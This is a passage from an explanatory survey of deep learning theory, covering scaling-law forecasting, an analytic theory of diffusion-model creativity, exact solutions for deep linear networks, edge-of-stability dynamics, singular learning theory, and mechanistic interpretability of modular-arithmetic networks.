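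The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of tasks and one family of curves, and Lourie and colleagues note that better methods of measurement and fitting might make more tasks predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this. It replaces the chosen formula with a neural network trained on the records of publicly available models. The network forecasts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training data. This forecasting problem is easier than OpenAI's, however, because the network has already seen part of the accuracy record.

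### Forecasting individual images

A scaling law forecasts one average over many test examples. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attempts a stricter test, which is to calculate each pixel of the picture that a trained network will generate.

A diffusion model makes images out of random noise. Its developers add varying amounts of noise to the training images and train a network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, they start with pure noise and remove a little at each step, using the network's estimate.

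The estimate with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average of the training images. An image at distance d from the noisy one has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the noise level, with an adjustment if the images are rescaled. As the generated picture comes closer to one training image, the weight of that image rises, which pulls the picture closer still, until it is an exact copy. A network that minimized its loss perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must fall short of this optimum in some helpful way.

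Kamb and Ganguli derive the new images from two constraints on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first, locality, means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The second, equivariance, means that if the input shifts sideways, the output shifts with it. They then solve for the best estimate that obeys both constraints, which is again a weighted average, but with separate weights for each pixel. These weights depend on how closely the patch around the pixel resembles each same-sized patch, at any position, in the training images. Distant parts of a picture can therefore come to match patches from different training images, which makes the picture a mosaic.

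Their simplest example has just two training images, one all black and one all white. Without the constraints, the process can produce only those two. With patches of three by three pixels, it can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the nine-pixel square around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the trained network the same 100 samples of noise for each dataset. They measured agreement by r², the squared correlation between the pixel values of the two outputs, which is 1 for a perfect linear match. The table gives the median r² for two kinds of convolutional network. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and CelebA (faces). "Copying" means the unconstrained formula, which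 can only reproduce training images.

| Dataset | ResNet: theory | ResNet: copying | U-Net: theory | U-Net: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks generated some trousers with three legs and some tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same garments from the same noise. In the late steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each leg forms without any information about how many others there are.

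But the forecast is not complete before training, because Kamb and Ganguli set the patch size at each step by comparing the formula's estimates with those of the trained network. The patch size shrinks as the noise is removed, and they have no way to predict it. They also chose between two versions of the theory for the U-Net on CelebA, where dropping equivariance raised the agreement from 0.85 to 0.90. Faces are centred in these pictures, and this network can work out where a pixel lies. The figures in the table come from networks that removed the noise in 150 steps, while the formula took 20. When both took 20, agreement for the CIFAR-10 U-Net fell from 0.90 to 0.82, and nobody has explained why the mismatched comparison works better.

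Agreement drops further for networks with self-attention, a kind of layer that lets every part of an image influence every other part. On CIFAR-10 the median r² for such a network was 0.77, well above the 0.48 for copying. In the most common type of result, the network produced a recognizable object where the formula produced a patchwork. *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, the abstract of a later talk by Kamb, also claims accurate predictions for more powerful models, but only early in their training.

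Researchers also dispute where the locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes it to the images instead of the architecture, because nearby pixels in photographs tend to have similar values. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the networks' estimates depended on distant but related pixels, such as those of the other eye. However, *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that slight changes to a U-Net trained on the same 1,000 faces greatly changed the pictures it produced. Depending on the variant, a local convolutional network could produce copies of its training images or severe blurs. So neither the statistics of the images nor locality can be the whole explanation. A theory can therefore closely match the outputs of several networks before researchers have settled why it succeeds.

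### Four kinds of prediction

These forecasts differ in how strongly they test a theory. The weakest kind is interpolation, which means predicting the result of a run within the range of those used for the fit. The two sets of constants for the scaling law agree at 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, within the range of the original runs, so an accurate forecast there could not have shown which set was right.

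Extrapolating a fitted curve is a harder test, because the trend may bend outside the measured range. OpenAI's loss forecast passed this test for a model trained with at least 10,000 times as much computation as the models used to fit the curve, while Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size failed it. A failure shows that the curve was wrong but not which part of the reasoning to change, since there may have been little reasoning behind the curve.

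Transfer means applying a rule or a set of constants in a new setting without refitting them. Engineers rely on it when they tune a learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Kamb and Ganguli tried it by applying the patch sizes measured on a ResNet, unchanged, to the network with self-attention. Lourie and colleagues compared the two studies and found that many curves for task scores do not transfer.

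The most demanding kind of forecast is derived from the architecture, the data and the learning rule, without fitting. In the one-parameter example of gradient descent, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηx², which depends only on the learning rate η and the input x. Kamb and Ganguli derive the form of their answer in this way but still need the patch sizes. According to Simon and colleagues, no method can yet reliably derive scaling-law exponents in realistic settings.

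A prediction that ranks higher on this scale is not necessarily more accurate. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, show that Kamb and Ganguli's formula belongs to a broad class of formulas that differ in how they weight pixels when comparing images and in how they combine the results. For three related formulas, they replaced the all-or-nothing patches with adjustable weights and fitted these to a trained network's outputs on CIFAR-10, which reduced the error in all three cases. An engineer who only wants to reproduce the network's behaviour should prefer the fitted version, although less of it is derived.

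### Whether an accurate fit is a theory

Those who answer yes can appeal to the history of physics. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and Simon and colleagues put scaling laws in the same category as Kepler's laws, Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for circuits. A power law with five constants summarizes hundreds of training runs, rules out most of the results that could have occurred, and has changed how companies spend their computing budgets. It also gives later theorists a definite result to derive.

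The argument that accurate forecasts are not enough is that a fitted curve doesn't show when it will stop holding. Kepler's laws apply to any planet, but the constants of a scaling law are specific to one architecture, text dataset and training method, and for task scores even the shape of the curve can change. Lourie and colleagues therefore want a theory of why predictable scaling occurs, and they think it should identify exactly when scaling is unpredictable. More accurate curves would not provide such a theory.

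The forecasting network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* predicts task scores better than the simple curves do, so by accuracy alone it is the better theory. But it is itself a trained network whose workings nobody has explained, which makes it hard to defend accuracy as a sufficient standard. Defenders of forecasting can reply that a theory must also be short enough for a person to understand, or that it must follow from the training process, though either reply adds a requirement beyond accuracy.

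## Approximate laws derived from the training process

The laws of learning mechanics would follow from the training process itself, unlike scaling laws, which forecast the loss without deriving it from anything. Simon and colleagues chose the name because they see training as a kind of motion, in which gradients move the parameters through the space of possible values much as forces move objects through physical space. They look for a few coarse statistics whose typical behaviour theorists can calculate without following every parameter, just as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking the molecules. They care more about accurate predictions of the average case than about rigorous limits on the worst case.

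They set out seven desiderata for the finished theory.

| Desideratum | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | The theory starts from a first-principles description of training and eventually explains any assumption it makes along the way. |
| Mathematical | It makes unambiguous quantitative statements. |
| Predictive | Simple, repeatable measurements confirm each major claim. |
| Comprehensive | One picture covers the training process, the internal representations and the final parameters, at a useful level of detail. |
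| Intuitive | It offers simple insight and avoids needless technical complexity. |
| Useful | Engineers need far less hyperparameter tuning and can predict the effects of their choice of data, and AI safety work gains firm foundations. |
| Humble | It states where it stops applying. |

No such theory exists yet, but Simon and colleagues argue that one is emerging and offer five lines of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Large networks become easier to analyse in limits such as infinite width. Simple empirical laws, including scaling laws, describe several large-scale quantities. Theorists have worked out what some hyperparameters do. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size while halving the number of steps often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. Finally, some behaviour recurs in very different systems. Diffusion models with different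 architectures, for instance, can produce almost identical images from the same noise.

### An exact solution for deep linear networks

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear operations, so each layer only multiplies and adds. A single layer could produce the same outputs, but the extra layers change how the network learns, because the output depends on products of parameters from different layers.

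In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training equations for such a network with one hidden layer. They used singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into independent components. Each component pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. If the data list the properties of living things, a strong component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

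Let p be the weight that carries a component into the hidden layer and q the weight that carries it out again. The network then represents the component with strength a = pq. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor:

dp/dt = q(s − a),  dq/dt = p(s − a)

If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, and in suitable units of time

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is close to zero, speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. Suppose the data contain a component of strength 3 and one of strength 1, and a starts at 0.001 for both. The stronger component reaches half its full strength at time 1.33 and the weaker one at 3.45. The table gives the percentage of each that the network has learned.

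| Component | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 3 | 12 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strength 1 | 1 | 5 | 29 | 75 | 96 |

At time 2 the network has nearly finished learning the stronger component and has barely begun the weaker one, so the loss falls in stages with a plateau between them. The stages are an effect of depth, because a linear network with no hidden layer would learn the same data without them. Its equation is da/dt = s − a, and from a start near zero every component reaches half strength at the same time.

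The solution also bears on why training succeeds. The loss of a deep linear network is non-convex, but wherever its gradient is zero, the network has either reached the lowest possible loss or is at a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some direction.

Saxe and colleagues assumed very small training steps, inputs rescaled so that they are uncorrelated, and starting weights aligned with the components of the data. This alignment keeps the components from competing with each other. When they started linear networks from small random weights instead, the formula was still a good approximation, though the networks learned somewhat later than it predicted. The formula also worked reasonably well for a network with a tanh nonlinearity, which squashes each unit's output to between −1 and 1. That network learned 32 items with 1,000 features each, and they cautioned that the match probably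 depends on the problem.

The order of learning carries over most widely to nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues report that these networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and theorists have found that smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large parameters strengthen this bias. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, gives an example from psychology, where researchers had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants acquire concepts. Deep linear networks qualitatively reproduce much of that behaviour, including the way broad categories split into finer ones.

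In the equations above, p² − q² never changes during training because of a symmetry in which doubling p and halving q leaves the output the same. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, have the same symmetry. A similar quantity therefore stays constant in those networks if the training steps are very small, and stochastic gradient descent changes it only slightly and in predictable ways.

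The timing formula is harder to apply elsewhere because it requires the components of a linear relationship, and most of what an image classifier has to learn is not linear. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) tries to address part of this problem by analysing ReLU networks using linear modules.

### The edge of stability

The equations of Saxe and colleagues describe gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. Real steps can be large enough to make training diverge, as with a learning rate of 0.3 in the one-parameter example. More generally, suppose the loss near its minimum is ½cx², where x is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature. The gradient is cx, so a step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηc, and training diverges once c exceeds 2/η. In the example, the curvature is 8, so the limit on the learning rate is 0.25.

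The curvature of a network's training loss varies by direction in parameter space, and the largest curvature is called the sharpness. According to textbook theory, gradient descent with learning rate η works only where the sharpness is below 2/η.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness during full-batch training, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. One experiment used a small network, 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The sharpness rose to 200. The parameters then began to oscillate more and more widely along the sharpest direction, as the calculation predicts, and after about 215 steps the training loss shot up.

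But the run did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but declined in the long run. Cohen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate partway through a run, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began climbing again and stopped only at the new threshold.

They found the same pattern in eleven kinds of network trained on photographs, in a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained on text, and in deep linear networks. For standard image classifiers it is practically unavoidable. When they trained a VGG network along the gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To be stable at that peak, the learning rate η would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16 the network finished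 in 329 steps, although the stability threshold, 2/η, is only 12.5 at that rate. Convergence proofs that require the sharpness to stay below 2/η therefore do not cover any learning rate that an engineer would choose for such a network.

The regularity has exceptions. The sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with the cross-entropy loss it usually drops near the end of training. A more serious limitation is that the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value when engineers train on small random batches, as they almost always do. Higher learning rates and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions.

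### Averaging out the oscillations

Damian and colleagues later explained why the swings do not grow without limit. The toy loss ½yx² illustrates the mechanism with a valley, where x is the distance from the floor and y is the curvature of the walls. The gradient with respect to y is ½x², so a swing to either side lowers y. With a learning rate of 0.1, the swings grow only while y is above the threshold of 20. If training starts at y = 21 and x = 1, they grow by about 10 percent per step at first. After ten steps they have reached 1.8, but y has fallen to 19.9, so they start to shrink. In a real network the sharpness tends to climb again, and the cycle repeats.

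With several unstable directions the swings interact and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by describing only the average path. The displacement x averages to zero over a few swings, but x² does not, so the swings leave behind a steady push towards lower sharpness. For one unstable direction the average path obeys

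dθ/dt = −η [ ∇L(θ) + ½σ² ∇S(θ) ]

Here S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. At the threshold, Cohen and colleagues set σ² to the one value at which the downward push on the sharpness exactly cancels its tendency to rise, rather than fitting σ² to the run. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. They call the resulting smooth path the central flow. A more general version handles any number of unstable directions.

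To test the central flow, they ran it and gradient descent from the same starting parameters on six architectures. Three were image networks trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, and three were sequence models, including a transformer, trained on an artificial sorting task. The distance between the two sets of parameters generally stayed small throughout training, whereas ordinary gradient flow drifted away from gradient descent once the run reached the edge of stability. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs, and it predicted the size of the oscillations even where they looked erratic.

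The equation separates two effects of the learning rate, which sets both the speed of training and the limit on sharpness along the path. The same method also revealed that the oscillations of RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, steer training into flatter regions, where the optimizer can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues removed this steering from the equations, training became slower. An engineer who valued low curvature only because it might help generalization would not have expected it to speed up training.

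The central flow gives a far more detailed prediction than a scaling law, and it holds for unsimplified networks. However, it works less well at high learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, after large spikes, and in networks with ReLU units or other abrupt operations. It does not yet cover random batches or momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. Calculating it also takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could test it only on small networks and small datasets, although they see no sign that the behaviour changes with scale.

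The derivation is also informal. It relies on the experimental finding that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, and it does not explain why the sharpness rises. Theorists can prove that it rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. Fully rigorous results have so far required simpler objects. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent shows the same behaviour, and proves why training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

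### Singular learning theory

Simon and colleagues count singular learning theory as a second programme with the same goal and different tools. Its central question is which of many possible solutions a learning process will favour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian learning, which does not settle on one set of parameters. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over all parameter values and multiplies the weight of each value by exp(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it, so the region with the lowest free energy ends up dominating. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives, to leading order,

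free energy = nL + k log n

with L now standing for the lowest loss in the region. The number k, the learning coefficient, measures how little room the region has for parameters that are nearly as good as the best ones. In a classical statistical model k is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular, meaning among other things that many different parameter settings can compute the same function, and their k can be much smaller.

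*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates singularity with the loss x²y² on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. Parameter values with a loss below 0.0001 fill 5.6 percent of the square, and k is ½. For the ordinary bowl x² + y², they fill 0.008 percent, and k is 1. The function x²y² also appears in deep linear networks. If a component is absent from the data, then s = 0 and its squared error is (0 − pq)² = p²q².

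The formula trades accuracy against simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and k = 50, and another has a loss of 0.11 and k = 10. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,461 and 1,192, so the simpler solution is favoured. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,576 and 11,115, so the more accurate one is favoured. The free energies are equal at about 43,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on free energy. If the formula were exact, the odds would favour the simpler solution by more than 300 to 1 at 42,000 examples, and the more accurate one by more than 2,000 to 1 at 43,500.

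Researchers in this programme hope that such switches explain why networks often learn in stages. The analogy is loose, because the Bayesian switches occur as the dataset grows, while ordinary training stages occur as the optimizer takes more steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls its link to stages in stochastic gradient descent a conjecture.

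Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian learning, because the calculation is infeasible. The theory therefore applies to them only if gradient descent favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. The main argument that it does is based on the noise from random batches. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent approximately samples from a Bayesian distribution: small steps, batches much smaller than the training set, and noise that varies slowly with the network's weights. The distribution has a "temperature" that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that gradient descent with added noise drifts towards more singular solutions, and that this drift becomes very strong near them.

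These conditions are demanding. Full-batch gradient descent corresponds to a temperature of zero, at which the loss term completely outweighs the complexity term, so accuracy no longer trades off against simplicity. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a common model of the noise also assumes that minima are shaped like ordinary bowls, which those of neural networks are not. Cohen and colleagues point out that the usual random-noise models turn into gradient flow as the batch grows to the full training set, and gradient flow describes training at the edge of stability poorly. Such models therefore cannot be accurate for every choice of hyperparameters.

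Direct comparisons give the Bayesian side some support. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports that a Bayesian theory of one kind of transformer component agrees with networks trained by Adam, a standard optimizer. But the comparison excludes runs that got stuck in poor minima, and an ideal Bayesian learner cannot get stuck. The comparison therefore shows that the theory can describe successful training, but not how often training succeeds.

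Another approach drops the claim that the whole training run is Bayesian. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the parameters at each moment of training as a separate small Bayesian model. Researchers sample nearby parameter values, with a penalty for distance, and can use them to estimate a local learning coefficient. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that changes in this coefficient during training correspond to qualitative changes in a model's behaviour, and that researchers have used the method on language models with up to 100 million parameters. These measurements are useful, but they would look the same if something other than free energy had selected the solutions. Whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is still a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety*.

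### Which desiderata these results meet

All of this work is mathematical, and much of it is intuitive. For example, networks learn strong components first, and swings across a valley push training towards flatter regions. The central flow is arguably the most predictive, since it follows the training path of small but ordinary networks without being fitted to it. The deep linear solution is just as precise for deep linear networks but only roughly right for others. Singular learning theory's sharpest predictions are about a learner that nobody uses at scale.

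No result is fully fundamental. Saxe and colleagues derived everything from the learning rule, but their networks can represent only linear relationships. The central flow applies to realistic networks, but its key condition comes from observation. Singular learning theory derives its formula from Bayes' rule, which engineers do not use to train networks.

The results are furthest from being comprehensive. The central flow does not use the fact that the function being trained is a neural network, so it cannot describe what the layers learn or how well the network will do on new data. The deep linear solution does describe internal representations, and singular learning theory has a theorem about generalization, again for Bayesian learners. Nobody has combined the three into one theory.

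The best evidence of usefulness comes from another part of the programme, the rules for transferring learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones. Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. The results are humble in that the researchers state their assumptions and report failures. But humility also requires knowing where a theory stops working, and Cohen and colleagues found the limits of the central flow by trial. The only way to learn whether the central flow will track a new network's training is to run both and compare them.

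## Accounts of the algorithms that particular networks learn, and whether they add up

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation inside a network's layers, which the central flow does not describe. They analyze trained networks to find circuits, the sets of internal parts that together carry out a task, much as an engineer might work out what an undocumented program does from its machine code.

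Researchers who study the algorithms networks learn argue that understanding a network requires knowing how it arrives at its answers, which can't be learned from the loss. Two networks with the same loss may use different methods, and will then behave differently on unusual inputs or after someone changes a part. A person who knows the steps each network follows can predict these differences. The loss can also stay flat while the network changes a great deal internally, as it did in the best-known success of this approach.

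### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network had to give the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113, so the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on the others stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data before rising to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed rise in 2022 and called it grokking.

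Nanda and colleagues concluded from the parameters that the network represents numbers as positions on a circle. The hours on a clock face are 30 degrees apart, so 9 + 5 becomes 270 + 150 = 420 degrees. That is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network can compute this result from sines and cosines in three steps.

1. It represents each input by the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.50) for 5.
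2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 + 0.50 = 0.50
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87
3. It gives every possible answer, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock. The highest score wins.

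With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions apart, and adds up the scores. If the five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. The more convincing evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect. In the table, "frequencies" means the sine and cosine waves that belong to the five circles.

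| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions of hidden activity that feed those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73. Deleting everything outside the account improved the network's performance, while deleting what the account describes ruined it. These ablations leave little doubt that the network relies on these five frequencies, but they are weaker evidence about how it combines the two inputs. The account also has no equally good formula for the remaining 79 hidden units.

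### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

A researcher chooses which ablations to try, and a wrong explanation may pass them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the stricter test of using the explanation to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should make it possible to skip most of the inputs. An explanation is better if it permits a shorter proof, or a guarantee closer to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method therefore tests an explanation's simplicity as well as its accuracy.

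Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In these networks, attention (the operation that sets how much each input contributes) gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it. The network then copies the number with the most weight. The table compares three of their 102 proof strategies.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (percent) |
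|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also use the description of how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2 |

The second proof works because a network of this design that answers correctly on a suitable set of simple sequences must also answer correctly on mixtures of them. The third goes further and replaces much of the network with the simplified description. It gave tighter guarantees for networks that matched the description more closely, as a measure of understanding should. But the guarantee also depends on the prover's skill. Without one trick for combining two error terms, it falls from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

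Noise is a larger obstacle. Real parameters differ slightly from any tidy description, and a proof must allow for the worst possible combination of these differences unless it rules that combination out. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a correct account of a deep network could still yield a weak guarantee, and they suggest arguments about typical errors may have to replace proofs.

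### One task, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found evidence that networks learn modular addition in different ways. If they all learned it the same way, an account of one would amount to a small general law. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59, a standard one and one whose attention always weights the inputs equally. Both networks place the numbers on circles. The standard one appeared to add angles, a method they call the Clock. The other averages the two points, which they call the Pizza because the average lies inside the circle.

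On the clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 o'clock again. But 10 and 4 also add up to 2 o'clock, and the midpoint between them is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The Pizza's score for the correct answer therefore contains an extra factor, |cos((A − B)/2)|, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8 percent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

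When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched sharply between the two methods, and some used neither. An account of one network might therefore be wrong for another that does the same task equally accurately.

In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute how different the Clock and the Pizza are. They treat both as versions of a more abstract method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after several divisions can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a trained network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to all the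 groups. By this theory, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues observed that growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), concluding that the Clock's representation does not occur naturally in practice. They found that the hidden units in both of the example networks that Zhong and colleagues released form the same flat disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. They also prove that the Clock's representation cannot arise under conditions that trained networks almost always met.

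If they are right, the most closely examined account in the field was wrong about how the network combines its inputs, although it identified the five frequencies correctly. Ablations that remove whole frequencies could not have revealed the mistake, because both methods use the same ones. The abstract algorithm covers more networks, but it alone does not let us predict that a network will do poorly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

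### Rival readings of the same networks

Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithm learned by networks with the same design. A network can learn to combine permutations, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. This would extend the rotations used in modular addition to a wider family of tasks. According to *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), the network instead sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and finds the answer by elimination. The paper recommends treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

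Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions fit the individual hidden units but neither explains how the units work together. In their account, each permutation shuffles a small set of points, such as the corners of a tetrahedron when there are four objects, and each hidden unit deals with one pair of points. These units have both properties that the earlier papers reported.

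Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs for 100 networks trained on five objects. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 networks, and checking took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It gave no guarantee for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these didn't fit the explanation, some because they lacked certain pairs of points.

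The proofs exposed a gap that other tests might have missed. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that had supported the coset explanation on a network for which it could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. They caution that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the prover may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

Better tests might eventually rule out all but one account, but only if the evidence determines a single account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this assumption using networks that were each trained on a simple logical function and were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits in the same network could each reproduce its behavior, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network's internal states, and one algorithm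 could match different parts of the network.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to larger networks. A logical function of two inputs has only four cases, so many explanations will fit, and a richer task might rule out more of them. But nobody could list and check every candidate explanation for a large network. Requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, or preferring the one with the shortest proof, would leave fewer explanations, but not necessarily only one.

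### How cases could become a theory

Even a perfect account of one network is closer to anatomy than to a general theory. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and expect each to help the other. Accounts of individual networks could add up to a general theory if the same mechanisms recur across models, if laws govern how mechanisms form, or if researchers can define the parts that make up mechanisms.

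**Recurring mechanisms.** Multiplication is one of the clearest examples of a recurring mechanism. Earlier researchers thought that networks used a messier method for multiplication than for addition, because every frequency seemed to be involved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the frequencies chosen for the analysis. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplication amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 equals 2³ and 4 equals 2², so their product is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, as in addition. But finding this pattern required knowing the relevant number theory, and no comparable theory exists for most of what networks learn.

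Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that the internal representations of networks become more alike as the networks grow, even if some train on images and others on text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

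Global measures compare the overall pattern of two networks' internal activity on the same inputs. Even unrelated networks get a positive score, which grows with the number of units per layer divided by the number of inputs, so wide networks look more alike than narrow ones. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

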